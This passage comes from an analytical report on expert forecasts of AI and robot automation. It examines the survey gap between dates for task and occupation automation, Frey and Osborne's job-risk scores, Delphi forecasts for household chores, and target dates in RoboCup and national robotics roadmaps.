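Fear of disruption may add to the gap, but it cannot explain most of it. Suppose both groups had the same event in mind, and the FAOL group differed only in allowing for a disaster that ends scientific progress for good. By 2051 the HLMI curve is above 50% and the FAOL curve is at 20%, so the FAOL group would have to think such a disaster was at least 60% likely by then, leaving at most a 40% chance that science is still advancing. Between 2051 and 2110 the HLMI curve rises by less than 30 percentage points, so the FAOL curve should rise by less than 12, but it rises by 30. A temporary disaster could produce this late rise, but it would still have to be very likely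 by the middle of the century.

Grace's team also suggested that some respondents gave the date when society would actually automate the jobs, despite the instruction to consider feasibility. This would make the FAOL date later, since laws, unions and customers can delay the adoption of a working machine. Some may have done so, but the 2022 questionnaire repeated the instruction in the question about the last job, which came immediately before the FAOL question.

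The remaining possibility is that people think of an occupation as more than a collection of tasks. "Task" suggests something short with a clear goal, while an occupation also involves deciding what needs doing, dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility when something goes wrong. The survey allows a good test of this because it asked about AI research both as a task and as an occupation. Respondents expected machines to be able to carry out a machine-learning study and write a publishable paper by 2042. They expected the full automation of AI researchers to come after that of surgeons, which they forecast for 2053. The forecasts for a central task of the job and for the whole job are therefore more than a decade apart, although neither involves a robot.

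Part of that gap is reasonable, because the two standards differ. For the first, a machine only has to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, starting from a research question that someone else has chosen. To automate the occupation, machines must do all of it better and more cheaply than people. But the HLMI standard is just as strict and covers every task an AI researcher does, and its forecast date is earlier than the occupation's.

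The HLMI group may not have taken "every task" literally. The 2023 respondents put the solution of a long-standing mathematical problem in 2050, three years after the date for machines that can do every task. The difference is small and different people answered the two questions, so it may be chance. It could also be that people who read "every task" picture a generally capable AI and don't check it against the hardest tasks they can think of.

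Question order and the broader meaning of "occupation" are the explanations that best fit the answers, but Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. A future survey could measure the effect of question order by asking half of the FAOL group about all occupations first.

### Years or probabilities

A smaller change in wording also has a large effect. In 2023, respondents who filled in years put HLMI 17 years away, while those who filled in probabilities put it 34 years away. Both formats measure the same probability curve, so the 17-year difference cannot reflect a belief about technology.

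The individual answers, which Adamczewski tabulated, show the effect before any curves are fitted:

| Question | Median number of years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Median probability for fixed numbers of years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

People who filled in years typically gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while those who filled in probabilities gave it only 30%. The last column uses 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL because of a mistake in the 2016 survey, which the team kept so that results would remain comparable.

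The same thing happened with individual jobs. For retail salespersons, about 85% of the people who gave years expected a 50% chance by 2043 or earlier. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance by 2043 was only 50%.

The gap between tasks and jobs appears in both question formats, so the format does not explain it. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, respondents gave a median of 20 for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. When asked for the probability 20 years ahead, they gave medians of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. But the format effect suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out from the details in the question. A list of difficult occupations could easily influence such an answer.

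Grace's team also estimated when AI would reach human level in a third, rougher way. They asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extending this progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But this estimate is based on progress in separate research areas, many of them unrelated to robots, so it is weak evidence about physical work.

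### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski proposed a single forecast that combines the two questions. The new analysis makes three changes to the calculation.

Adamczewski's first change was to the curves. The gamma curves that Grace's team used generally cannot pass through all three of the points a person gave, and some of the fits were poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three points exactly. This made almost no difference to the combined forecast, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

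The second change, which matters more, was to take the median of everyone's probabilities for each year, whereas Grace's team had averaged them. The median gives less weight to people with extreme views and produces a steeper curve, with later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. Adamczewski had very low confidence that using the median was an improvement.

Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers and gave the two questions equal weight, even though more than twice as many people had answered the HLMI question. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

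The argument for pooling is that readers will remember only one date and usually choose the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Grace had raised the same concern about the 2022 results in an announcement shared by Stein-Perlman (2022) in *2022 AI expert survey results*, describing the headline HLMI date as biased because it left out the FAOL answers.

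Pooling makes sense if the two questions are different wordings of one question. If respondents understood them as different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either. The date also depends on giving the two questions equal weight, and weighting every respondent equally would have made it earlier.

Adamczewski's charts of how much respondents disagreed may be more useful than the new date. In the pooled answers, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. Opinions on FAOL were even further apart. For 2080 and 2100, one large group gave probabilities near zero and another near 100%. The published median of 2116 therefore falls between these two groups, and few respondents may believe that FAOL has an even chance of arriving by around then.

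### What the gap implies about robots

HLMI already includes physical work, so the 69-year gap does not estimate how long robots will trail AI. A respondent who took the definition literally and gave a median date of 2047 was giving at least a 50% chance that machines will by then cook, repair roofs and perform surgery better and more cheaply than people. The FAOL date sets a much looser limit, since it implies only at least a 50% chance that machines will do all paid manual work by 2116.

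The questions about specific physical work are a better guide to what these researchers expected from robots. In 2023 they gave dates of about 2035 for truck driving, 2040 for house wiring and some time after 2053 for surgery. The surgery date is inconsistent with the 2047 forecast for all tasks, which suggests that some of the HLMI group were not thinking about the hardest manual work. This is the best evidence in the survey that 2047 is too early as a forecast for robots. But surgery also requires medical judgement, so the difficulty of manipulation may not fully explain its late date.

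A survey could measure the expected delay directly by asking the same people for two HLMI dates, one for all tasks and one for only the tasks that a person can do at a computer. The existing anonymized responses are public. If they include the job each person named as the last to be automated, researchers could also check whether people who named a manual trade gave later FAOL dates than people who named a desk job.

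## Expert judgements of which physical jobs and chores can be automated

Other studies asked experts which jobs and chores machines could take over, often without asking for a date. The best known, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), scored 702 US occupations and put 47% of US employment at high risk of "computerisation", meaning automation with computer-controlled equipment, including robots. Later researchers revisited this result, gave the list of jobs to other experts and adapted the approach to housework.

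### From 70 labels to 702 scores

Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, started by labelling the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. They read each job's description in the O\*NET database and asked whether, given enough data, "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could perform its tasks. They labelled a job 1 (automatable) only if the answer was yes for every task, and otherwise 0. They labelled 37 jobs as automatable and 33 as not.

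They then described all 702 occupations with nine O\*NET variables, which stand for three kinds of ability that they thought machines lacked:

- Perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job involves cramped spaces and awkward positions.
- Creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- Social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others.

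In O\*NET's examples, screwing in a light bulb takes a low level of manual dexterity, packing oranges into crates quickly takes a medium level, and performing open-heart surgery takes a high level.

A classifier, which is a program that learns from labelled examples, extended the labels to the other 632 occupations. It assigns each occupation a hidden number f, with similar numbers for jobs that have similar values on the nine variables. It then converts f into a score between 0 and 1:

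P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and an f of 2 gives 0.88. The classifier also scored the 70 labelled jobs, because Frey and Osborne accepted that some of their labels might be wrong. Waiters were labelled 0 but scored 0.94, and surveyors were labelled 1 but scored 0.38.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half. They repeated this a hundred times. Given one job labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the classifier scored the first higher about 89% of the time. This shows that the nine variables help predict the labels, but not that the labels are right. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) similarly objects that there is no information on whether the classifier sorted the jobs correctly.

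### Plumbers, electricians and furniture makers

| Occupation | Label by hand | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Electricians | None | 0.15 |
| Plumbers | Not automatable | 0.35 |
| Upholsterers | None | 0.39 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | Not automatable | 0.69 |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | None | 0.71 |
| Carpenters | None | 0.72 |
| Furniture finishers | None | 0.87 |
| Cabinetmakers | None | 0.92 |
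| Software developers (applications) | None | 0.042 |
| Mathematicians | None | 0.047 |
| Computer programmers | None | 0.48 |
| Accountants and auditors | Automatable | 0.94 |
| Paralegals | Automatable | 0.94 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | None | 0.98 |
| Data entry keyers | Automatable | 0.99 |

Part of the ranking matches what robots can do in 2026. Laundry work scores far above electrical work, and the AI researchers in Grace's 2023 survey expected the same order.

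Other scores are hard to defend. Electricians score 0.15, but their helpers score 0.74, and installers of security and fire alarms, who also run cable through buildings, score 0.82. Frey and Osborne labelled none of these three jobs by hand, so the differences come entirely from the nine variables and the patterns the classifier learned from other jobs.

A job can get a high score even if robots do not acquire the worker's manual skill, so the 0.92 for cabinetmakers is compatible with Epoch AI's low rating of furniture assembly. Frey and Osborne allowed for work being simplified so that machines can do it. Their example was prefabrication, in which builders move work from an irregular site to a factory where conditions stay the same. Similarly, a machine that cuts identical panels could replace much of a cabinetmaker's work without being able to repair a chair.

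Among the office jobs, the score for software developers now looks far too low. It also conflicts with Frey and Osborne's own suggestion that even software engineering "may soon largely be computerisable".

### What the dexterity variables did

Frey and Osborne wrote that the problems of perception and manipulation were "unlikely to be fully resolved in the next decade or two". Thirteen years later, the ratings by Epoch AI bear this out. The scores, however, barely reflect that judgement, as the average level of each variable in low-, medium- and high-risk jobs shows:

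| Variable | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 |
| Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |

High-risk jobs require slightly more dexterity than the others, which suggests that the need for dexterity does not protect jobs from automation. Cramped work space comes closest to acting as a barrier, since it is most common in medium-risk jobs, which include most installation and repair work. High-risk jobs differ most clearly from the others in requiring less originality and social skill.

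The hand labels help explain this. The group had labelled sewing machine operators, electronic equipment assemblers and sheet metal workers as automatable. The classifier could learn from such examples that a job needing skilled hands but little originality is easy to automate. It gave people who sew by hand a score of 0.99, the same as watch repairers.

### Why a score is not a date

The labels behind the scores came from a question about existing equipment that named no future date, so a score of 0.92 does not mean a 92% chance of automation by a particular year. Frey and Osborne described the high-risk jobs as automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They declined to predict how long the engineering problems would take to solve, though they also suggested reading the scores as "a rough timeline", with high-scoring jobs automated first. The order of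 the scores can therefore be compared with the order in which jobs are automated, but there is no deadline for any single job.

The 47% is the share of employment in occupations that score above 0.7, not a forecast of job losses. It includes all laundry workers, whose occupation scores 0.71, but no housekeeping cleaners, whose occupation scores 0.69.

Some forecasts still have vague deadlines. In 2026 the consultancy Oxford Economics estimated that up to 20% of US jobs were at high risk of automation by robots over "the next decade or two", according to eWeek's *Economists Warn*.

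### Tasks instead of jobs

Frey and Osborne's method treats everyone in an occupation alike. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, took into account that workers in the same occupation do different tasks. They estimated that 9% of jobs in 21 countries were automatable, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. ZEW's summary of its study, *Digitisation Challenges Far Fewer Jobs in the OECD Than Expected*, gives a period of two decades, ending in about 2036.

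Stephany and Lorenz (2021) explain in *The Future of Employment Revisited* that Arntz and colleagues combined survey data on the tasks within each job with experts' judgements about US jobs. This lowers the total number of jobs counted as high risk. For example, if an occupation scores 0.8 and employs 100 people, counting by occupation puts all 100 at high risk. If 15 of them do mostly routine work and the other 85 also advise customers or train colleagues, counting by tasks may include only the 15.

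The fall from 47% to 9% therefore comes mainly from counting differently and is weak evidence about robots. A plumber who also quotes prices and explains repairs to customers is harder to replace, however good robots become at fitting pipes. Other task-based estimates were also well below 47%. One by Dengler and Matthes, cited by Stephany and Lorenz, put 15% of German workers in jobs with a high risk of automation.

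### Roboticists, AI experts and newspaper readers

The labels came from a small group. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked three much larger groups which of the same 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades. The robotics experts had published at ICRA, a leading robotics conference, or were fellows of the robotics society of the IEEE, an engineering association. The AI experts had published at two general AI conferences. The third group had read an article on The Conversation, a news and opinion website.

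| Group | People | Average number of jobs at risk, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 473 | 36.5 |
| Frey and Osborne's group | Small workshop group | 37 |

Roboticists were the most cautious, but they differed from the AI experts by two jobs, which could be due to chance (p = .096). Walsh reported only totals, so the two groups may still have disagreed about manual jobs.

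The readers' average was almost the same as the original total, but they had just read an article that discussed Frey and Osborne's report, so their agreement is not independent support for that total. They also expected machines to be able to do most human professions by 2039, more than two decades earlier than either group of experts did.

Disagreement within each group was larger than the differences between groups. The standard deviation was about ten jobs in every group, even though Frey and Osborne had chosen these 70 jobs because they felt sure of the answers. Walsh did not rerun the classifier with the new labels, so it is unclear how much the experts' caution would have reduced Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate. The two-decade forecast period ends in 2037.

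### Forecasts for seventeen household chores

In *The future(s) of unpaid work* (2023), Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues objected that Frey and Osborne had treated the labels as objective facts and had barely described how the labellers reached them. Lehdonvirta's team regarded the labelling as forecasting, in which it matters who the experts are. They recruited 65 AI experts, with similar numbers of men and women, from universities, corporate research and business in the UK and Japan.

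From September 2020 to June 2021, the experts took part in a Delphi exercise, in which people answer separately, see the group's anonymous results and may then revise their answers. For each of 17 chores, the experts estimated what percentage of the time people then spent on it "can be automated" in five and in ten years. After seeing the others' estimates and explanations, 57 of the 65 experts changed at least one answer.

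| Chore | Share of time automatable in 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Other shopping | 39% | 50% |
| Dish washing | 33% | 47% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% |
| Laundry | 29% | 43% |
| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% |
| Household and car maintenance | 25% | 36% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
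| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |
| Average of all 17 | 27% | 39% |

The 39% is a simple average across chores, so pet care counts as much as cooking, however long each takes. It is also a share of time, not a probability. An expert who answered 44% for folding might have expected a machine that folds towels and T-shirts and leaves the rest to people.

The target dates for the five-year forecasts fell between September 2025 and June 2026. The 31% forecast for folding is defensible as an estimate of what is feasible, because laboratory robots can fold common garments, though slowly. It was far too high as a prediction of the time households would actually save. Robots can still do only small parts of cooking, so the 32% forecast for cooking was too high even as an estimate of what is feasible, unless the experts expected much of the automation to come from smarter ovens and other appliances.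 They could count these because the instructions defined automation as any use of AI.

Cleaning is harder to judge because robot vacuum cleaners were already on sale when the experts answered, and the question concerned the time people still spent on it. The forecast of 45% for grocery shopping is more plausible, since software can choose and order food without handling it. Teaching a child relies mainly on language, but the experts, who answered before ChatGPT appeared, ranked it below cooking and folding. That ranking now looks wrong.

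Experts in the UK were more optimistic than those in Japan, with ten-year averages of 42% and 36%. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that people in the UK associate technology more with replacing labour. The difference between men and women depended on the country:

| Group | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Men, UK | 34% | 46% |
| Women, UK | 28% | 38% |
| Women, Japan | 26% | 38% |
| Men, Japan | 22% | 35% |

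Lehdonvirta and colleagues connect the Japanese men's pessimism with how little housework men do in Japan. Only 52% of Japanese men aged 20 to 59 reported doing any, compared with 88% of men in the UK. Some Japanese men on the panel wrote that demand for machines that do housework would be low given their cost, while one of the women pointed out that people already pay for expensive vacuum cleaners and rice cookers. The explanation is plausible, but by the ten-year forecast Japanese men and women were only about two percentage points apart, and the experts were not a random sample.

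Differences between individuals were much larger. Averaged over all the chores, the most pessimistic expert expected 9% of the time to be automatable in ten years and the most optimistic expected 72%. Some of this spread may come from experts reading the question differently. The instructions were to consider only technical feasibility, but many experts also considered cost and whether people would accept the machines. This was especially common for childcare, so the low figure for childcare partly reflects doubts about whether parents would accept the machines.

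### The 2018 forecast for all paid tasks

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people attending three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They asked what percentage of human tasks AI systems could feasibly do, and defined human tasks as all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do, which includes physical work. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten.

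The median forecasts also gave even odds that AI systems could together do half of all tasks within 10 years (about 2028), 90% within 25 years (2043) and 99% within 50 years (2068). Respondents thus expected the step from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%. They were not asked which tasks would come last, so it is unclear whether they had manual work in mind.

The answers about the share of tasks ranged from nearly none to nearly all, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought they had little value as precise forecasts. Many respondents were also overconfident. Of the 157 people the researchers classed as experts, 41 gave a probability of 0% or 100% to at least one uncertain event in the next few years, such as the arrival of highly automated cars.

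Nobody has counted the tasks that all AI systems could do in 2023, but there is a partial check for language models. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) calculates the share of tasks in each family of jobs that language models can complete without human editing. It multiplies the share of tasks on which a model might save at least 10% of the time by the share of models' answers that experienced workers rated at least minimally sufficient, using ratings that Mertens and colleagues had collected. The result was 12% in construction and extraction, 42% in legal work and 52% in computer and mathematical work.

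Legal work ranked tenth of the 22 families, so 12 families were at or below about 42%. The figures also pool models released between 2023 and 2025, and the earliest were weaker than the average. Other systems, such as warehouse robots, could do some more tasks, but probably not enough to close the gap in most manual work. So the forecast of 40% by 2023 was probably too high, though it may have been only a few years early.

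Whether the 60% forecast for 2028 comes true may depend on robots. About a third of the US workers whom Sartor and colleagues could match across their data are in seven mainly manual job families, from construction to food preparation. If tasks are spread across families roughly as workers are, and AI can do a fifth of the tasks in those seven, it would have to do about four-fifths of the tasks in all the other families, including nursing and personal care, to reach 60%. That would be a lot for software alone to achieve by 2028.

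### How language models reversed the order

In 2013 the jobs that seemed safest were mostly well paid and required a degree, and Frey and Osborne found a strong negative relationship between their automation scores and both wages and education. Because of language models, computer and mathematical work is now the job family most exposed to AI, and construction is the least exposed. The AI company Anthropic reports that language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, although its model Claude covered only 33% in practice.

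The reversal was only partial, because office and administrative jobs, which Frey and Osborne placed mostly at high risk, are still highly exposed, at 90% in the same theoretical measure. The largest changes were for software developers and mathematicians, who moved from low risk towards high exposure, and for manual workers such as carpenters and roofers, who moved the opposite way.

Measures of AI exposure mostly give physical tasks low scores, which makes the measures look more consistent with each other than they are. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) compares a new index with four earlier measures and finds weaker correlations once it leaves out physical tasks. Researchers need a separate measure to rank manual jobs by what robots might do.

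Sartor and colleagues built one from 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping, tool use and walking over rough ground, and the 52 human abilities that O\*NET lists. A language model rated how closely each capability relates to each ability, and they scaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Adding up the 16 ratings for an ability a gives its relatedness to robotics, R(a). An occupation's exposure is the weighted average

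E = Σ w(a) R(a) / Σ w(a)

where the weight w(a) depends on how important the ability is in that occupation and what level of it the work requires. The table gives the results in standard deviations above or below the average occupation, alongside an existing measure of exposure to language models.

| Job family | Exposure to robots | Exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
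| Transportation and material moving | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Production | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| Installation and repair | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Building and grounds maintenance | 0.69 | −1.12 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | 1.45 |
| Legal | −1.43 | 1.39 |

The two measures put the 22 job families in almost exactly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Exposure to robots is highest in jobs that pay little and require little education, much as Frey and Osborne's risk scores are. Hand sewers rank near the top on both. Telemarketers, whom Frey and Osborne ranked as most at risk, are third from the bottom for exposure to robots.

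Sartor and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound on where robots could affect work. It leaves out what current robots can do, what they cost and what the law allows. It also adds up the capabilities separately, so a job such as wiring a house does not count as harder for requiring several at once.

Frey and Osborne treated dexterity as an obstacle to automation, but in the newer measure a need for dexterity raises a job's exposure, because robot makers are trying to build that skill. Electricians can therefore be highly exposed to robots in general and still be among the last workers robots could replace.

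## Target dates in robotics challenges and national roadmaps

Governments, research associations and competition organizers also publish dates for robot abilities, but many of these are targets chosen to attract effort or money, rather than forecasts of when robots will have those abilities. Competition organizers may set a target they privately expect to miss, and it can still be useful if it gets many research groups working on the same problem.

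People often confuse target dates with forecasts because both usually take the form "robots will do X by year Y". The headline of The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they're coming for the human World Cup* ends with "by 2050", which makes it read like a journalist's prediction, but the article describes the date as a pledge.

### RoboCup's match against the world champions

RoboCup is an annual robot competition that began in 1997, the year the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. According to RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon*, the founders thought chess was no longer enough of a challenge and chose football because it needed a body as well as a mind.

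RoboCup's goal is for a team of "fully autonomous humanoid robot soccer players" to beat the winner of the most recent World Cup, under FIFA's official rules, by the middle of the 21st century. The target date is usually given as 2050.

RoboCup calls this a landmark project, meaning that a football robot would have little social or economic effect by itself but would be a major achievement for the field. The founders proposed it as a grand challenge for the next 50 years and defended that period by analogy. They said about 50 years passed between the first digital computers and Deep Blue, and between the Wright brothers' first aircraft and the Moon landing, though the second gap was really 66 years. Nobody estimated how long each missing ability would take to develop, so the date contains very little information about robots.

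The conditions also leave much unspecified. Football's official rules are meant for people, so they don't limit a player's weight or top speed. They also forbid players to use electronic or communication equipment, a rule that robots cannot obey literally. A team of very heavy, very fast machines might follow every other rule and still not give what Robotics and Automation News (2025) calls "a fair match". The organizers would have to adapt the rules, and the world champions would have to agree to play against machines that could injure them.

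RoboCup has approached the goal by making its contests harder from year to year. The first humanoid event had a few limited challenges instead of a full match. In Robohub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level*, RoboCup trustee Alessandra Rossi says the organizers will focus more on humanoids and merge two leagues: the Standard Platform League, in which every team programs the same model of robot, and the league for child-sized humanoids. The merged league will write a new roadmap to 2050.

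In June 2025, university teams in Beijing played three-a-side soccer matches with autonomous humanoid robots. Teams from that event also entered RoboCup in Salvador, Brazil, in July. A year later, in Incheon, South Korea, physical humanoid robots played 11 against 11 for the first time. The Next Web reports that the robots' legs and bodies are now reliable enough for teams to compete mainly on software, but that the gap to human players is still huge.

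RoboCup took 29 years from its founding to hold a match with full teams, and 24 years remain until its 2050 target. The 11-a-side match is weak evidence about whether that is enough time. It shows that organizers can gather 22 humanoids that stay upright and follow a ball, but a match between robots is little guide to how they would do against people. Matches against human amateurs, and later professional youth teams, would be a much better test. Even a win in 2050 would not imply that robots could do housework, because robots can improve quickly at running, as in the 5 km race, without learning to handle objects.

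### The ten grand challenges of 2018

In January 2018 the journal Science Robotics published ten grand challenges, chosen by an expert panel with the help of an open online survey. Seven concern underlying technology: new materials and ways of making robots, designs inspired by or built from living tissue, power and energy, robot swarms, exploration of extreme environments, AI for robots, and brain–computer interfaces. The other three are social interaction, medical robots, and ethics and security.

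The panel expected that the areas on its list might produce breakthroughs or have a significant effect on research or society within five to ten years (2023 to 2028). This is closer to a forecast than RoboCup's goal is, but nobody can score it, because the panel did not date each challenge separately or define what would count as solving it, and "may have" an effect is compatible with any outcome. None of the ten headings is manipulation, although difficulty with manipulation holds back most of the household tasks that other forecasters ask about.

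### How engineers wrote the US roadmaps

The American robotics roadmaps are much more detailed. Henrik Christensen, a roboticist now at UC San Diego, led the first one in 2009 with support from the Computing Community Consortium, a body that helps American computer scientists plan research. New editions followed in 2013, 2016, 2020 and 2024. The first edition identified ten areas of research and set targets for each at 5, 10 and 15 years (IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine, 2012).

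About 120 people from industry and universities produced the 2009 edition of the US robotics roadmap. More than 160, including government programme managers, attended the workshops for *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013), and 79 attended those for the Computing Community Consortium's *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2020). The 2013 participants started with what businesses and the public might want from robots, then listed the abilities that robots lacked, and finally identified the research that could supply them. The roadmaps' goals came from group discussion and have no probabilities attached, so readers can't tell whether the contributors thought a goal was 90% or 20% likely to be met by its date.

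The wording varies between target and forecast, sometimes within one edition. In 2013 the contributors introduced their goals for service robots as "possible with sustained research and development", but wrote that driverless cars "will be capable" of driving in any modern town within five years. Their five-year goal of an after-school robotics programme in every public secondary school in the country was clearly a wish. In 2020 they wrote that robot grippers "could be capable" of certain feats, but used "we expect" for teams of robots, provided that research received appropriate investment.

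A goal that depends on funding is a conditional forecast. If M is the event that robots reach the milestone on time and F is the event that funding continues, the ordinary probability is

P(M) = P(M | F) × P(F) + P(M | no F) × P(no F)

Suppose engineers think a milestone has a 60% chance of being reached with steady funding and a 20% chance without it, and they think funding is as likely to stop as to continue. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 40%. The engineers could honestly call the milestone likely "with sustained research" while expecting to miss it.

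The 2009 roadmap led to the National Robotics Initiative, a joint research programme of several federal agencies that began in 2011. The Computing Community Consortium's *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2024) reports that the programme had an annual budget of over $100 million and that the government ended it at some point in the previous four years. The loss of this funding would be a reasonable explanation if robots miss the 2013 edition's goals for 2028, but it is a weak one for any missed 2018 goals, because the programme was still running then.

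### Robot hands from edition to edition

The roadmaps repeatedly cover robot hands, so readers can follow the same goal over time. The 2013 roadmap described hands mainly by their number of joints and their sense of touch. The 2020 roadmap kept the progression from simple to complex hands and set higher requirements for each stage.

| Horizon | Goal set in 2013 | Goal set in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | By 2018, hands with few independent joints grasp objects robustly with the whole hand | By 2025, robots with two simple hands covered in touch sensors change their grip on simple shapes without putting them down |
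| 10 years | By 2023, hands with ten or more joints also manage "limited dexterous manipulation" | By 2030, robots with more complex hands adjust their grip while the object is moving in the hand |
| 15 years | By 2028, complex hands with touch sensors almost as dense as a person's handle the objects that factory workers use | By 2035, similar hands grasp unfamiliar objects at high speed and handle them with nearly human skill and reliability |

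Progress between these editions disappointed their contributors. In 2016 the most advanced robots could grasp about as well as a one-year-old child but needed at least the dexterity of a young child, according to UC San Diego's announcement of that year's roadmap. Christensen told an audience that autumn that dexterous grippers were developing more slowly than expected, according to Xconomy's *New U.S. “Roadmap” Lays Out Routes to Accelerate Robotic Technologies* (2016). In 2020 the contributors described reliable grasping of unfamiliar objects as unsolved "despite over 40 years of research".

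A hand with almost human touch was fifteen years away in 2013, and it was still fifteen years away in 2020. Several other goals moved in the same way:

- In 2013 the contributors wanted robots that could work from an approximate map, use stairs and carry out tasks on several floors by 2023. In 2020 they set a very similar goal for 2030.
- Robots that act on their own in completely unstructured, changing surroundings moved from 2028 to 2035.
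- Vehicles that can drive anywhere a person can also moved from 2028 to 2035.

In each case the date moved by seven years, exactly the time between the two editions. This is partly because the contributors made the goals harder. The hands in the 2035 goal must handle unfamiliar objects, the robots in the 2030 and 2035 goals must have legs, and the vehicles must be on sale to a wide public. But the main reason is probably the format, which gave contributors three slots to fill, at 5, 10 and 15 years. They put the hardest version of each ability in the last slot. A date chosen this way reflects how hard a goal is compared with others on the list, and gives little indication of how many years it will take.

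For manipulation, the 2024 contributors dropped this format. They listed research aims, such as touch sensors that cover a whole robot arm and skills that carry over from one robot to another, but set no years for them. They also noted that commercial touch sensors had hardly changed in a decade, repeating the 2020 contributors' wording.

### Help in the home

*A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013) set the most ambitious dated goals for home robots. It envisaged a demonstration by 2023 of a robot that learns a complex task "such as meal preparation in a regular home" by watching someone do it. Robots with arms were also to be safe enough by then to work alongside people in every kind of home. By 2028, a companion robot would help with a variety of chores and adapt its skills to its owner.

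The later editions are more cautious about home robots. In 2020 the Computing Community Consortium's contributors wrote that a home robot that fumbles 5% of the objects it picks up is unacceptable. This is a useful standard because developers often advertise success rates of about 90% in robot demonstrations. In 2024 the contributors described companion robots that could give older people reminders, encourage them to exercise and fetch objects, but again gave no dates.

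An expert panel at Stanford made a forecast about home robots in AI100's *Home Robots 2030* at almost the same time as the 2016 roadmap. Based on trends already under way, the panel expected cheap 3D sensors from the games industry to speed up the adoption of home robots, and cloud computing to let robots in different homes share data. It was predicting these changes rather than calling for them. The forecast is harder to check than the 2013 targets, which at least name the task and the place, because it gives no list of chores and no success rates.

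### Europe, Japan and China

European planners put less emphasis on dates. An early research agenda sorted future machines into six types, from robot workers to robots for education and entertainment, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *Roadmap to the Future*. The later *Robotics 2020 Multi-Annual Roadmap For Robotics in Europe* (2015) grades abilities such as manipulation by level and focuses mostly on how research projects could raise a robot from one level to the next. This avoids the problem of recycled dates, and the levels are more useful to an engineer than a year would be, but it leaves few European milestones to score.

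Japan has a long series of forecasts and also a target, Goal 3 of the Moonshot programme, which the government launched in 2020 to fund ambitious research. The aim for 2050 is robots that learn and act on their own alongside people, with physical abilities at least equal to a human's. The aim for 2030 is robots that behave well around people under certain conditions, and with which more than 90% of people feel comfortable. A poll could check the 90% figure, but it would measure public opinion more than robot ability, because people may feel very comfortable with a small machine that can't do much.

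The forecasts come from Delphi surveys, the method Lehdonvirta and colleagues used for household chores. Japan's government has commissioned one about every five years since 1971, covering all of science and technology. In recent rounds, experts have given separate dates for when each development will become technically possible and when society will start to use it. For robots, this is an advantage over the AI researcher surveys, where respondents were told to ignore adoption but may not have done so. Readers can also compare the Delphi answers with the government's promises, because the experts give their own expectations regardless of those promises.

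China's targets are the most immediate. In November 2023 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published guidance on humanoid robots. By 2025 the ministry wanted humanoids in mass production, two or three Chinese companies with global influence, and breakthroughs in what it called the robots' brain, cerebellum and limbs. By 2027 it wanted a secure supply chain, an internationally competitive industry, and humanoids working throughout the economy.

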